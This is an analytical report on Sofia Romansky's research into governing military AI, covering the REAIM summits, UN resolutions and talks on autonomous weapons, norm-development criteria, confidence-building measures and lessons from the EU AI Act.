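# Sofia Romansky on Governing Military AI and the REAIM Process

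## Sofia Romansky, HCSS and the three REAIM summits

Sofia Romansky is a strategic analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, and works on how states might govern the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). She was also project coordinator of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch government started this expert body, and HCSS served as its secretariat. The Commission shares its name with REAIM, a series of intergovernmental summits on responsible AI in the military domain, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. At each summit, some governments endorsed a voluntary document on how armed forces should develop and use AI.

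Romansky came to the subject from politics and the study of information in war. According to her HCSS profile, she first studied at the University of Amsterdam, where her bachelor's programme combined politics, psychology, law and economics. She then took a master's at Leiden University and the Clingendael institute, in international relations and diplomacy. Her master's thesis was about digital humour in Ukrainian responses to Russia's invasion, and in 2022 she studied the military use of information in the war's first seven months. Her research on AI covers international norms, the hardware and software behind autonomous systems, and the effect of generative AI on social stability. It also covers confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps, such as exchanging information, that reduce mistrust between states. The University of Colorado's speaker profile *Sofia Romansky*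 (2026) also lists her as a guest expert in a NATO education programme, where she is helping to write a reference curriculum on AI as a tool of military power.

### Autonomous weapons and the wider field of military AI

Much of the international debate has concerned lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition of them. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) calls LAWS a small but important subset of military AI.

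Military AI includes much more than autonomous weapons. An army may use AI to forecast when a vehicle will need repair, sort drone footage or train recruits. It may also use a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and makes recommendations, such as a target for an officer to approve or reject. Because a person makes the final choice, a rule written for autonomous weapons might not cover such a system, though its errors can be just as deadly.

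Since 2016 the main UN forum on autonomous weapons has been the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It produced 11 guiding principles in 2019 and then stalled, according to *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. By the spring of 2023 many states favoured banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the others, but India, Israel, Russia and Türkiye opposed this. Military AI as a whole had no UN process of its own, and the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed its first resolution on the subject only in 2024.

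That record largely explains why the Netherlands and South Korea opened a separate forum. REAIM could take up every military use of AI, include companies and academics as well as diplomats, and produce a text without first settling the treaty question. But Romansky notes that REAIM has no established process behind it, whereas the GGE rests on an existing treaty. Many governments would still rather negotiate inside the UN, as Yasmin Afina found in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), a summary of five regional consultations that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) facilitated in 2025.

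### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Dutch government co-hosted the first summit with South Korea on 15 and 16 February 2023. Its outcome document, the Call to Action, has no legal force. Most of the passages Romansky quotes are recommendations that states share lessons on reducing risk, trade information with companies and researchers, and compare good practices so that each understands the others' national policies. They also include the principle that all states, especially developing countries, should be able to benefit from the technology. Romansky's table of initiatives gives 57 endorsers for the Call to Action.

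South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024. The Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom co-hosted it, an arrangement meant to keep any one country from dominating, as DW reported in *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). Regional consultations in the first half of that year had contributed to the summit's blueprint.

REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) has 20 points and is again an invitation. It asks states to follow international law, adopt national strategies and keep humans accountable, since responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". It calls for people to keep appropriate judgement and control over the use of force, and stresses human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also assures governments that none of this should hamper research and innovation.

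Romansky's table lists 64 endorsers of the Blueprint, though it misprints the year as 2023 instead of 2024. China declined to endorse it. An expert at UNIDIR defended the document's modesty to DW, arguing that moving "too fast, too soon" would keep many countries from engaging at all.

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. In *Summit 2026*, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the aim was to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures". The resulting text, REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026), has 28 paragraphs, with separate recommendations for national practice, international cooperation and work with industry. One paragraph notes the Commission's report. Another warns that capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking that systems are reliable, and names artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as possible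 cases. Like its predecessors, the text is non-binding, as Pandey (2026) notes in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

Support was lower this time. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The number of countries present may have been somewhat below 85, because the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), counted more than 80 delegations "from countries and international organisations".

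More governments have joined since. An undated list on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' page *A Coruña Declaration* has 45 names, roughly two thirds of them European. The United States and China are still absent, as are Russia, India and Israel. France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list.

The size of the drop from 64 to 45 is uncertain, because compilers took the counts at different intervals after each summit and the Spanish list may still grow. The absence of the United States matters whatever the final count. Several delegates said strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries wary of signing joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments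 want responsible limits but fear binding themselves while their adversaries stay free.

Li Chijiang, an arms control official at China's foreign ministry, led the Chinese delegation and presented a Chinese concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", as Geopolitechs reported in *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* (2026).

Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, its Ministry of Defence announced in *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security* (2026). Etyang (2026) reports in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* that Kenya will be the first African host and that its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, has promised a focus on practical implementation, including training and institutional readiness.

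On 30 October 2026 the UN First Committee adopted a resolution that mandates structured dialogues on military AI, to be held alongside REAIM in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun report this in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), and add that states have yet to agree, in REAIM or at the UN, on what policy outcome they want.

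### Romansky's reading of the summits

Romansky published her assessment in May 2025, between the second summit and the third. It is friendly to REAIM but not uncritical.

Romansky praises the Call to Action for its attention to exchanging practices. She compares eight international initiatives on military AI or autonomous weapons and finds that only the Call and two others explicitly emphasize such exchange. The other two are regional statements on autonomous weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. She thinks this emphasis suits an early stage of discussion, when governments mainly need to reduce their uncertainty about one another. The Call may be less unusual than her count implies, because her own table also lists exchange of practices as a main focus of a declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023.

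She is more critical of how the meetings have spent their time, writing that most of the deliberation in forums such as the GGE and REAIM has centred on definitions, often with little result. The summit texts partly support this. Neither the Blueprint nor the Pathways defines AI, the military domain or "responsible", and the 2026 document still calls for participants to develop "shared understandings" of what AI does across military applications.

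However, the criticism no longer describes REAIM accurately. Afina describes a tabletop exercise in the 2025 consultations in which participants worked through buying and using fictional AI systems and responding to an incident. Most of the Pathways also concerns practice. The organisers seem to have turned to practical questions without settling the definitions.

Romansky also observes that states that take part in REAIM do not always endorse the outcome. The A Coruña summit, held after she wrote, is a stronger example than any she had then, since more than half of those present did not sign on the day. A state that hears how others test their systems may still learn something without signing, and Romansky treats the meetings themselves as a way to build confidence. But attendance shows only that a government was willing to talk.

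### The dispute over "responsible AI"

Critics objected to the phrase "responsible AI" almost at once. The Opinio Juris post, which grew out of a panel at the first summit, argues that the phrase is vague enough to weaken the push for binding rules. Everyone at The Hague could agree that militaries should use AI responsibly because each government could decide what counted as responsible. A government can then meet its own definition with a national code of conduct, and has less reason to accept a common rule.

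The post also criticizes many officials at the summit for speaking as if some states used AI responsibly and others automatically did not. On that view, a global rule has winners and losers, and a state that trusts itself but distrusts its rivals will see little point in being bound by it.

The account of the vagueness is convincing, but the claim about its effects is harder to establish. According to the post itself, the GGE had stalled by 2019, more than three years before the first REAIM summit, so the new phrase cannot have caused the original deadlock. At most, it gave reluctant governments a more comfortable position to take. Türkiye fits that suspicion, since it opposed the two-part plan for autonomous weapons in 2023 and appears on the 2026 list of endorsers.

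For Spain and Portugal, by contrast, a voluntary text has not replaced the demand for law. Both backed a call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons in March 2023, and both have endorsed the Pathways, which Spain sponsored.

Romansky accepts that terms such as "responsible AI" and "meaningful human control" are "still definitionally fuzzy", but holds that they are useful anyway. The engineers, company managers, officers and diplomats involved in a military AI system need some common terms before they can discuss its risks. A shared vocabulary can also correct misconceptions, such as the belief that any measure to limit harm must slow innovation, and persuade governments that their differences can be overcome. She does not offer it as a substitute for law. In her view, voluntary measures remain valuable alongside binding ones and may help bring them about.

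This answers only part of the objection. Romansky is right that people can work with a term before defining it, but critics worry that governments will settle for leaving it undefined. China's conduct shows that shared wording may commit governments to little. China declined to endorse the Blueprint, which says that military AI should be "human-centric". Less than two years later, it promoted "human-centered" military AI in A Coruña but again did not sign.

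A better way to test Romansky's position is to check whether the common vocabulary has gained more specific meaning over time. The 2024 and 2026 REAIM texts address many of the same topics, so readers can compare them point by point.

| Subject | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | Encourage effective procedures | Conduct reviews, in line with existing legal obligations |
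| Testing | Discuss testing and evaluation protocols further | Write testing into procurement rules; link each system to the uses for which it passed tests |
| Accountability | Humans remain responsible | The same, plus audit trails, incident reporting and after-action reviews |
| National organisation | Adopt strategies, policies and laws | Name a focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer |
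| Confidence-building | Encourage it in general terms | Share review methods, hold joint exercises, explore visits, consider crisis-communication arrangements |
| Human role | Appropriate involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force | Decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it; involvement depends on context, training, fatigue and risk |
| Nuclear weapons | Maintain human control over decisions on their use | No provision |

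The later document is more useful to a defence ministry that wants to act. For example, if a ministry approves an image-recognition system for spotting vehicles in open desert, the instruction on testing gives officials a reason to object when a commander wants to use it in a city. Nothing in the Blueprint is that detailed. The 2026 text also calls for a structured training period before personnel use a system in operations, and for research on interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs.

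The added detail has not brought firmer commitments. The Pathways opens its recommendations by inviting "all stakeholders, as applicable", and in many of the items that follow it asks states only to consider or encourage something. It says states should explore visits to one another's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security", a condition that would excuse almost any refusal. It sets no deadlines or numerical thresholds and gives no one the job of checking whether its recommendations are followed, so a government could endorse it without changing anything.

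The text has become less specific on two of the most serious subjects. It no longer includes the nuclear passage or the reference to human control over the use of force, although the paragraph on human judgement now lists the factors that should decide how closely people are involved.

The more precise, practical language probably did not drive governments away. China had already rejected the looser 2024 text, and the delegates who spoke to Reuters pointed to transatlantic tension. Romansky's vocabulary has produced better instructions for governments that were already willing, but it has not yet brought in the two largest military powers. Even perfect definitions would not remove the fear Brekelmans described, that a government would bind itself while others did not.

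## The 2024 study of norms and the many competing initiatives

Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, had already listed that fear among six obstacles to agreement. Tim Sweijs is director of research at HCSS and advised the Commission's secretariat. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published their paper in September 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. They ask which norms governments have begun to share on military AI, and how well those norms could work in practice.

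### How a norm spreads

An international norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave. Sweijs and Romansky distinguish social norms, which rest on a shared sense of what is appropriate, from legal norms, which states have written into law. If most armies expected one another to test a targeting system before using it in combat, that would be a social norm. A treaty requiring the tests would make it a legal norm.

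The 2024 study explains how norms spread using a model that the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1998. A norm emerges when "norm entrepreneurs", such as governments or campaigners, propose it and frame the problem it should solve. If enough important states accept it, a cascade follows, because each new supporter makes joining more attractive to the rest. In the last stage, internalization, the norm becomes part of how states see their interests and how they act. Real cases rarely move through these stages in a straight line, and the study places military AI near the beginning.

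Because social norms are voluntary and flexible, a government may endorse one only to improve its reputation or join the discussion. It may also interpret the norm so broadly that almost anything complies.

Sweijs and Romansky therefore judge norms by three tests:

- **Adoptability** is whether key states will accept the norm, given their interests and values. Each weighs the military advantage it might lose, and also looks at who else has joined.
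- **Verifiability** is whether anyone can establish that states comply. Inspectors might examine an AI system's technical features, or outside observers might monitor its use in the field.
- **Enforceability** is whether anyone can bring compliance about. The possible tools include export controls on chips, limits coded into a system, public condemnation and criminal prosecution.

### Six obstacles

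AI has no agreed definition and can serve almost any military task, from sorting images to proposing a plan of attack. The authors advise each initiative to pick a definition that suits its purpose instead of searching for a perfect one. The components of AI are also hard to control. Anyone can copy code and data across borders. Chips are physical, but many are dual-use, meaning they suit both civilian and military products, and older chips can often run a trained model.

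A third obstacle is the number of parties involved. One company may write the software and another may make the chips, then a ministry buys the system and a military unit uses it. Each has its own interests, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a failure. Verification is also difficult, because a drone with AI can look exactly like one without it, and its operators can switch the AI off or update the software after an inspector leaves. Sweijs and Romansky mention Israel's use of targeting tools such as "Lavender" in Gaza, where it was unclear how far AI had influenced or even determined the choice of targets.

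The fifth obstacle is competition between states, the source of the fear Brekelmans described. Uncertainty about how much AI will shift the balance of power adds to it. The last obstacle is the "AI power paradox", a term from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman. Rules are urgent because technology is moving faster than policy, but they also need to be written carefully because early rules shape later ones.

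These obstacles reinforce one another. A government that cannot check whether its rivals comply with a norm has good reason to fear being the only one that does. Better verification might therefore also make a norm easier to adopt, although the study treats verification and adoption as separate tests.

### How the authors compared 13 documents

Sweijs and Romansky reviewed 13 international texts, seven on military AI or autonomous weapons and six on AI in general, including the EU's AI Act and the OECD's recommendation on AI. They included the general texts because so much of the technology is dual-use, even though the AI Act does not apply explicitly to defence.

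They first looked in each document for a numbered or lettered list of principles, and searched the running text if they found none. They grouped what they found, compared the groups with the academic literature, and arrived at seven "focus areas".

Next they scored how much attention each document gave to each area, by its share of the words and the amount of detail. A single mention with little elaboration counted as low, several mentions with some elaboration as medium, and an area that took up most of a document's points as high. For example, international law scored low in the United States' Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, where it appears in one of ten points. It scored high in the 2019 guiding principles of the GGE on LAWS, where it appears in only four of 11, so they evidently did not apply the "most" rule strictly.

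They then assessed the areas against the three tests, though not always completely.

| Focus area | What it asks for | Adoptability | Verifiability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance with international law | Follow existing humanitarian and human rights law | High | Low | Low |
| Responsibility and accountability | Keep humans answerable throughout the life cycle | Relatively high | Difficult | Difficult |
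| Explainability and traceability | Understand systems and trace outputs to inputs | Medium | Feasible, though explainability is hard to measure | Complicated |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Anticipate and address harmful effects | Comparatively high | Potentially high after more work | Potentially good, but less so |
| Reliability | Make systems perform consistently and predictably | Comparatively high | No grade | No grade |
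| Governability | Let people detect problems and switch systems off | Relatively low | Comparatively higher | Low |
| Exchange of practices | Share good practices among those involved | No grade | No grade | No grade |

International law is easy to adopt as a norm partly because the documents require so little. Most do not specify which treaties or principles apply to which uses of AI. Without such criteria, or any agreed red lines, nobody can say exactly what would count as a breach.

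Explainability has better prospects because auditors can examine code and training processes, but the authors warn that more opaque models may perform better and that few officers could interpret an explanation without training. On bias, they complain that the documents mix up human rights, diversity and physical harm, and give no guidance on obtaining sound data. They also call for different reliability standards for different systems. A swarm of drones, for instance, may be dependable as a whole even if no one can predict what each drone will do.

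The low grade for governability is the least convincing. The ability to switch off a malfunctioning system features prominently in both NATO's principles and the US Declaration, which had 58 endorsers by Romansky's later count. To support the grade, the authors ask whose rules should apply when one country lends a system to another, and they point to China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons. These are real disagreements, but they don't show that governments object to being able to switch off a malfunctioning system.

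The 2024 study calls the exchange of practices "underdeveloped" but gives it no grades. It expects such exchange to split along existing alliances.

### Responsibility under the three tests

Responsibility and accountability show how a popular norm can fail in practice. Eleven of the 13 documents refer to responsibility explicitly. Few governments would want to say in public that nobody should answer for what a weapon does, and agreeing to the principle requires little of them, so its adoptability is high.

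Suppose a decision-support system labels a bus as a troop carrier, an officer accepts the label, and a strike kills the passengers. The developer may have used poor training data, the testers may have missed the fault, and the officer may have had only a minute to decide. To verify compliance, an investigator would need to know what each of them was supposed to do, but the documents refer to "human responsibility" or "meaningful human control" without specifying how duties are divided among the parties. Military secrecy and the opacity of the model would also make the investigation harder.

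Enforcement has the same gap. A court can punish a person only for breaching a definite duty, and criminal law is poorly suited to a disaster that arises from many small faults. Sweijs and Romansky therefore want states to be responsible alongside individuals. A state can stop the wrongful conduct, pay reparations and change its procedures. They also warn that if blame always falls on the person named as responsible, people will avoid the role.

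They propose writing criteria for each actor, perhaps starting from the way companies build responsibility into technical standards. The audit trails and incident reports that the 2026 REAIM text recommends would give investigators some of the evidence they need, but only if governments kept such records and let others see them.

### What the scores can show

Sweijs and Romansky call their scoring method "admittedly rough", but it works well for finding principles that many documents repeat with little substance. It also led them to recommend, sensibly, that governments move from concepts to technical and operational detail.

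Low attention to a principle is harder to interpret than the 2024 study suggests. The study infers that if many documents mention a principle but give it little space, states value it but haven't agreed on what it means in practice. But diplomats may also write little about a point because it is settled, and a one-line prohibition can matter more than a page of explanation.

The authors graded the norms on the three tests using their own judgement, based on how the documents justify each norm and on the scholarly literature, rather than deriving the grades from the word counts. Another pair of experts could accept every score for attention and still grade governability differently.

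Most importantly, the emphasis in a text is a poor guide to what states will do. For example, the US Declaration was one of the main texts in the field in 2024, but the United States has since suspended its work on it, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

### One forum or many

The eight initiatives in Romansky's 2025 comparison differ in subject, membership and legal basis.

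| Initiative | Subject | Participants | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE on LAWS (since 2016) | Autonomous weapons | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with observers | Treaty forum that decides by consensus |
| NATO strategy (2021, revised 2024) | Military AI | 32 allies | Six principles for responsible use |
| Belén Communiqué (2023) | Autonomous weapons | 33 Latin American and Caribbean states | Call for binding law |
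| REAIM (since 2023) | Military AI | Governments, companies and experts | Voluntary summit texts |
| US Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI and autonomy | 58 endorsers, mostly Western allies | Voluntary principles |
| Caribbean Community declaration (2023) | Autonomous weapons | 15 member states | Call for binding law |
| Freetown Communiqué (2024) | Autonomous weapons | 15 West African states | Call for binding law |
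| UN resolutions on military AI (since 2024) | Military AI | All UN members | Non-binding, by majority vote |

The number of initiatives depends on what one includes. The 2024 paper also covered a separate UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which is not on the later list.

In 2024 Sweijs and Romansky saw the many initiatives as an opportunity. They thought broad texts could build momentum and inform one another, and states could later put the details into specialised agreements and treaties. Eight months later Romansky was more wary, warning of duplicated effort, inconsistent rules and "forum shopping", in which governments favour whichever venue suits them best. She added that too many meetings could spread the participants too thin. She still valued the variety, since she counts the meetings themselves as confidence-building.

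Events at the UN since then give the optimistic view some support. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* says initiatives outside the UN helped widen UN discussions beyond autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also sponsored the UN's resolutions on military AI. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. A second resolution, in December 2025, called a three-day meeting in Geneva, which was held in June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices.

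Support grew each year. Romansky reports that 165 states voted for the first resolution in committee, with only Russia and North Korea against. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour at the Assembly in 2025. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the committee backed a third resolution with 171 votes in October 2026.

Adoptability depends on key states, so these totals are weaker evidence of a cascade than they would be if every state counted equally. The United States, the most powerful of those states, voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation objected that the text might start down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The United States did not attend the June meeting.

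The warning about forum shopping has also held up. Russia told the June meeting that it could accept a dialogue based on consensus, and proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue. Just Security calls the suggestion mischievous because US opposition had prevented that body from meeting formally on emerging technologies earlier in the year. Many major military powers prefer to keep talks on autonomous weapons in the GGE, where any state can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty also choose their venues, and Austria took the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 156 states backed Austria's resolution in committee in 2025.

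The overlap caused a problem in autumn 2026. The General Assembly's committee had to vote in October, but the conference that would decide the future of the GGE, whose mandate was ending, was not due until November. As Just Security pointed out beforehand, states could start a new process without knowing what would happen to the old one, or wait and lose momentum. In June most states had wanted a new UN process, and many had favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. The October resolution instead provided for a structured dialogue. Uncertainty about the GGE may explain some of the caution in that choice, but doubts about US participation could explain it equally well.

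Merging the forums would not have removed the main disagreement. The GGE already worked under a single treaty, on a narrow subject, with a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2026). It made progress in March 2026, when the number of states ready to negotiate on its draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Its chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

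AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the November conference then committed states to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. CNA (2026), under the same headline, attributed the weak wording to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

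The major powers avoid different forums, which is also a reason to keep several. China has not endorsed the last two REAIM texts, but it voted for the 2025 UN resolution and supports a new UN process. The United States has rejected a UN role much more firmly than it has rejected REAIM. Russia, which the REAIM organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine, came to the UN meeting in June and called REAIM "destructive". If governments kept only one forum, at least one of these three countries would probably stay out unless each had a veto.

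That argument supports having more than one forum, but hardly as many as there are now. In October 2026 UNIDIR announced another, for companies, governments and researchers working on military AI. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) described it as the first international forum for key players, although the first REAIM summit had taken place more than three years earlier, and found UNIDIR's director vague about what it would do. A small foreign ministry that wants a say in 2027 will have to follow this forum as well as the Nairobi summit, the structured dialogue in Geneva, the talks on autonomous weapons and the General Assembly's own debates.

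## Strategic stability, confidence-building measures and the EU AI Act

None of these forums is close to a treaty covering military AI as a whole. In her 2025 paper, Romansky recommends that governments adopt confidence-building measures in the meantime. She uses the European Union's AI Act, a law on civilian AI, as a guide to designing them.

### From uncertainty to escalation

The argument starts from governments' uncertainty about AI. AI could make armed forces much more efficient and might help countries with few soldiers catch up with bigger ones, but nobody knows how far it will shift the balance of power. Military systems are also hard to tell from civilian ones, because private companies lead development and armies may buy products that their makers never meant for war. And many models are opaque even to their developers, so a ministry could buy a system openly, declare its purpose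 honestly and still not know how it will behave.

Romansky argues that this uncertainty could push militaries to prioritise keeping up with their rivals over reducing the risks. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty, because a government that hides its systems leaves its rivals guessing too. Accidents can then escalate. If a navigation error sends a patrol drone across a border, the neighbouring army sees an incursion, while the drone's owner may need hours to find out what went wrong. Both may have to act before then. A direct line between the two headquarters would help, and the two sides could set one up without a treaty.

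The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses "strategic stability" to mean that countries perceive a stable balance of power, so war starts or escalates only if someone deliberately chooses it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. That system did not use machine learning. A machine-learning system would have to be trained mostly on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones, and an officer who trusted it too much might stop looking for its errors.

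The step from uncertainty to recklessness is the weakest in the argument. As Horowitz points out, uncertain leaders might instead become more cautious about what they hand over to algorithms. There is too little evidence to settle the matter. Horowitz expects a state's choice to depend mainly on how confident it is in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure of this has little reason to gamble on a fast but unproven warning system. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) likewise finds that alarmist accounts often exaggerate the general risks of new technologies, but that some specific threats to second-strike forces are real.

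Uncertainty is probably most dangerous among states that already feel vulnerable, which is reason enough to try to reduce it. But a government that worries about its deterrent also has the most to lose by revealing what its systems cannot do.

### Measures that do not wait for a treaty

Romansky distinguishes two types of confidence-building measure. Capability-based measures deal with what states possess. For example, two countries might limit their missiles and let inspectors count them. Behaviour-based measures deal with how states act and communicate. One example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1963 and used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to Puscas (2024) in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*.

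Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement for AI, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their naval activities. The new agreement would give armed forces a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning systems they deploy, making accidents with those systems less likely to lead to fighting.

Governments disagree about what confidence-building measures are for. Puscas records that in the talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan said these measures complement binding rules and cannot replace them, while Türkiye wanted to give them priority. A government that wants a treaty may therefore suspect that if confidence-building comes first, a treaty will never follow.

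Capability-based measures are harder to apply to AI than to missile silos, which inspectors can count and satellites can photograph. AI is hard to detect inside a weapon, according to the 2024 study, and a model's maturity and purpose are also hard to judge. Reading the code might not be enough. To learn how a model behaves, inspectors would have to run it in realistic conditions, which might reveal weaknesses that their own armed forces could exploit.

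For this reason Romansky puts more weight on communication. She writes that verification is not "strictly necessary" and that exchanging information can achieve its purpose without it. However, she leaves verification outside the scope of her paper, so she says little about what would ensure that the information exchanged is truthful.

### Honesty without inspection

Nothing in a purely voluntary exchange prevents a state from lying. According to an article in Lawfare, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no agreed rules that others can accuse the state of breaking. A state could also mislead more subtly by sharing selectively. For example, its defence ministry could publish an excellent and entirely accurate testing manual while quietly exempting its most dangerous systems.

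Whether this matters depends on what states share. They have strong reasons to mislead each other about capabilities, since a weak state may exaggerate to deter an attack and a strong one may hide a system to keep the advantage of surprise. Their interests are closer during an accident. If a commander calls to say that a drone has strayed, the other side can watch whether it turns back, and it will not believe the commander next time if the call was a lie.

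France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have publicly pledged to keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot readily check whether they keep these pledges, but Horowitz sees the agreement on human control that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 as evidence that both countries want to avoid an accidental war. He nevertheless calls confidence-building measures "not a panacea".

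Cold War history gives Romansky some support. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to voluntarily notify one another of major military activities, exchange information and allow observation. Verifiable measures followed in 1986, and the Vienna Document of 1990 included on-site inspections. Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states should draw on that later version for military AI.

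This history shows that voluntary information exchange can prepare the way for stricter measures. But the states involved later added verification, which suggests that they did not think exchange was enough. They were also exchanging information about large troop movements, which can be checked because they are difficult to hide, whereas software cannot be checked in this way.

Romansky's claim is therefore sound for hotlines and incident reports, but much weaker for statements about what a system can do or how well its owner tested it. Exchanging information also does little to reduce opacity, because a state cannot share what it does not know about its own models.

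### Four lessons from the AI Act

Romansky looks to civilian law because armies use the same techniques as civilian developers and often buy the same products. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after preparatory work that began in 2018 and negotiations from 2021 to 2023. She draws four lessons from the Act for international talks.

Romansky wants governments to turn principles into duties. The EU AI Act not only states that people should oversee AI but also requires developers to document their research and testing and show the records to authorities on request. Diplomats could borrow such rules for suppliers of military AI and concentrate on the duties that only soldiers and commanders have.

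She next recommends that governments sort uses by risk. They would first draw up an overview of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and then decide which uses to ban and which to allow under conditions. Romansky wrote in 2025 that no global initiative on military AI was doing this. She thinks sorting uses by risk would also make agreement easier, since governments that cannot define "responsible AI" might still agree that a particular use is too dangerous.

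She also recommends structured consultation. The EU set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to work out principles, while a Global Tech Panel connected civilian and security discussions. Companies influence regulation even without a formal panel, partly because their products shape what regulators come to treat as normal, but a panel makes some of that influence visible. Romansky considers the Commission and a roundtable run by UNIDIR and Microsoft the closest equivalents for military AI.

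Finally, she proposes an oversight body that could eventually support outside audits, standards for explaining AI outputs and methods for testing models, though it probably could not punish anyone. In the short term she expects a more modest body that gathers expertise and spreads good practice, and she suggests that UNIDIR could convene an expert panel or scientific advisory board.

Her precedent is the European AI Board, which she describes as an oversight body. Under the Act, however, the Board is made up of member states' representatives and mainly advises and coordinates, while national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the rules. The Board is therefore a better precedent for the modest version of her proposal than for the ambitious one.

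UNIDIR is a sensible choice for the modest version because it already works with both REAIM and the GGE. Romansky calls it neutral, but its rivals for influence may look at who funds it. According to Puscas's report, nine governments and Microsoft funded the institute's AI work at the time. The nine included the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, China or Russia. This need not stop UNIDIR from hosting discussions, but Moscow or Beijing would have obvious grounds to object if it began auditing their weapons.

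### Trying the tiers on military uses

The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, which Romansky summarises as follows.

| Tier | What the Act requires | Civilian examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Prohibition | Social scoring, manipulation that causes harm |
| High risk | An assessment before use, risk reduction, high-quality data, clear information for users, human oversight | Access to jobs and education, vehicle safety components, law enforcement |
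| Limited risk | Transparency, such as labels on AI content | Chatbots, deep fakes |
| Minimal risk | Voluntary codes of conduct | Spam filters, video games |

The risk tier for supply-planning software depends on how it is used. Minimal risk seems right for software that predicts how many tyres a base will need, since it has more in common with a spam filter than with a weapon. But if an army used the same program to decide which field hospital received the last of the blood supplies, an error could kill people, and the duties for high-risk systems would be more suitable.

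Nuclear command also has to be divided by use. A system that could launch a weapon without a human decision belongs in the prohibited tier, and Romansky notes that states are already converging on strict rules here. A model that only helps officers interpret warning data might count as high risk, but then it would need high-quality training data, and there is almost none from real nuclear attacks. Human oversight would also be difficult if the officer had only a few minutes and had learned to trust the model. A government might reasonably conclude that nobody can meet these requirements and ban this use as well.

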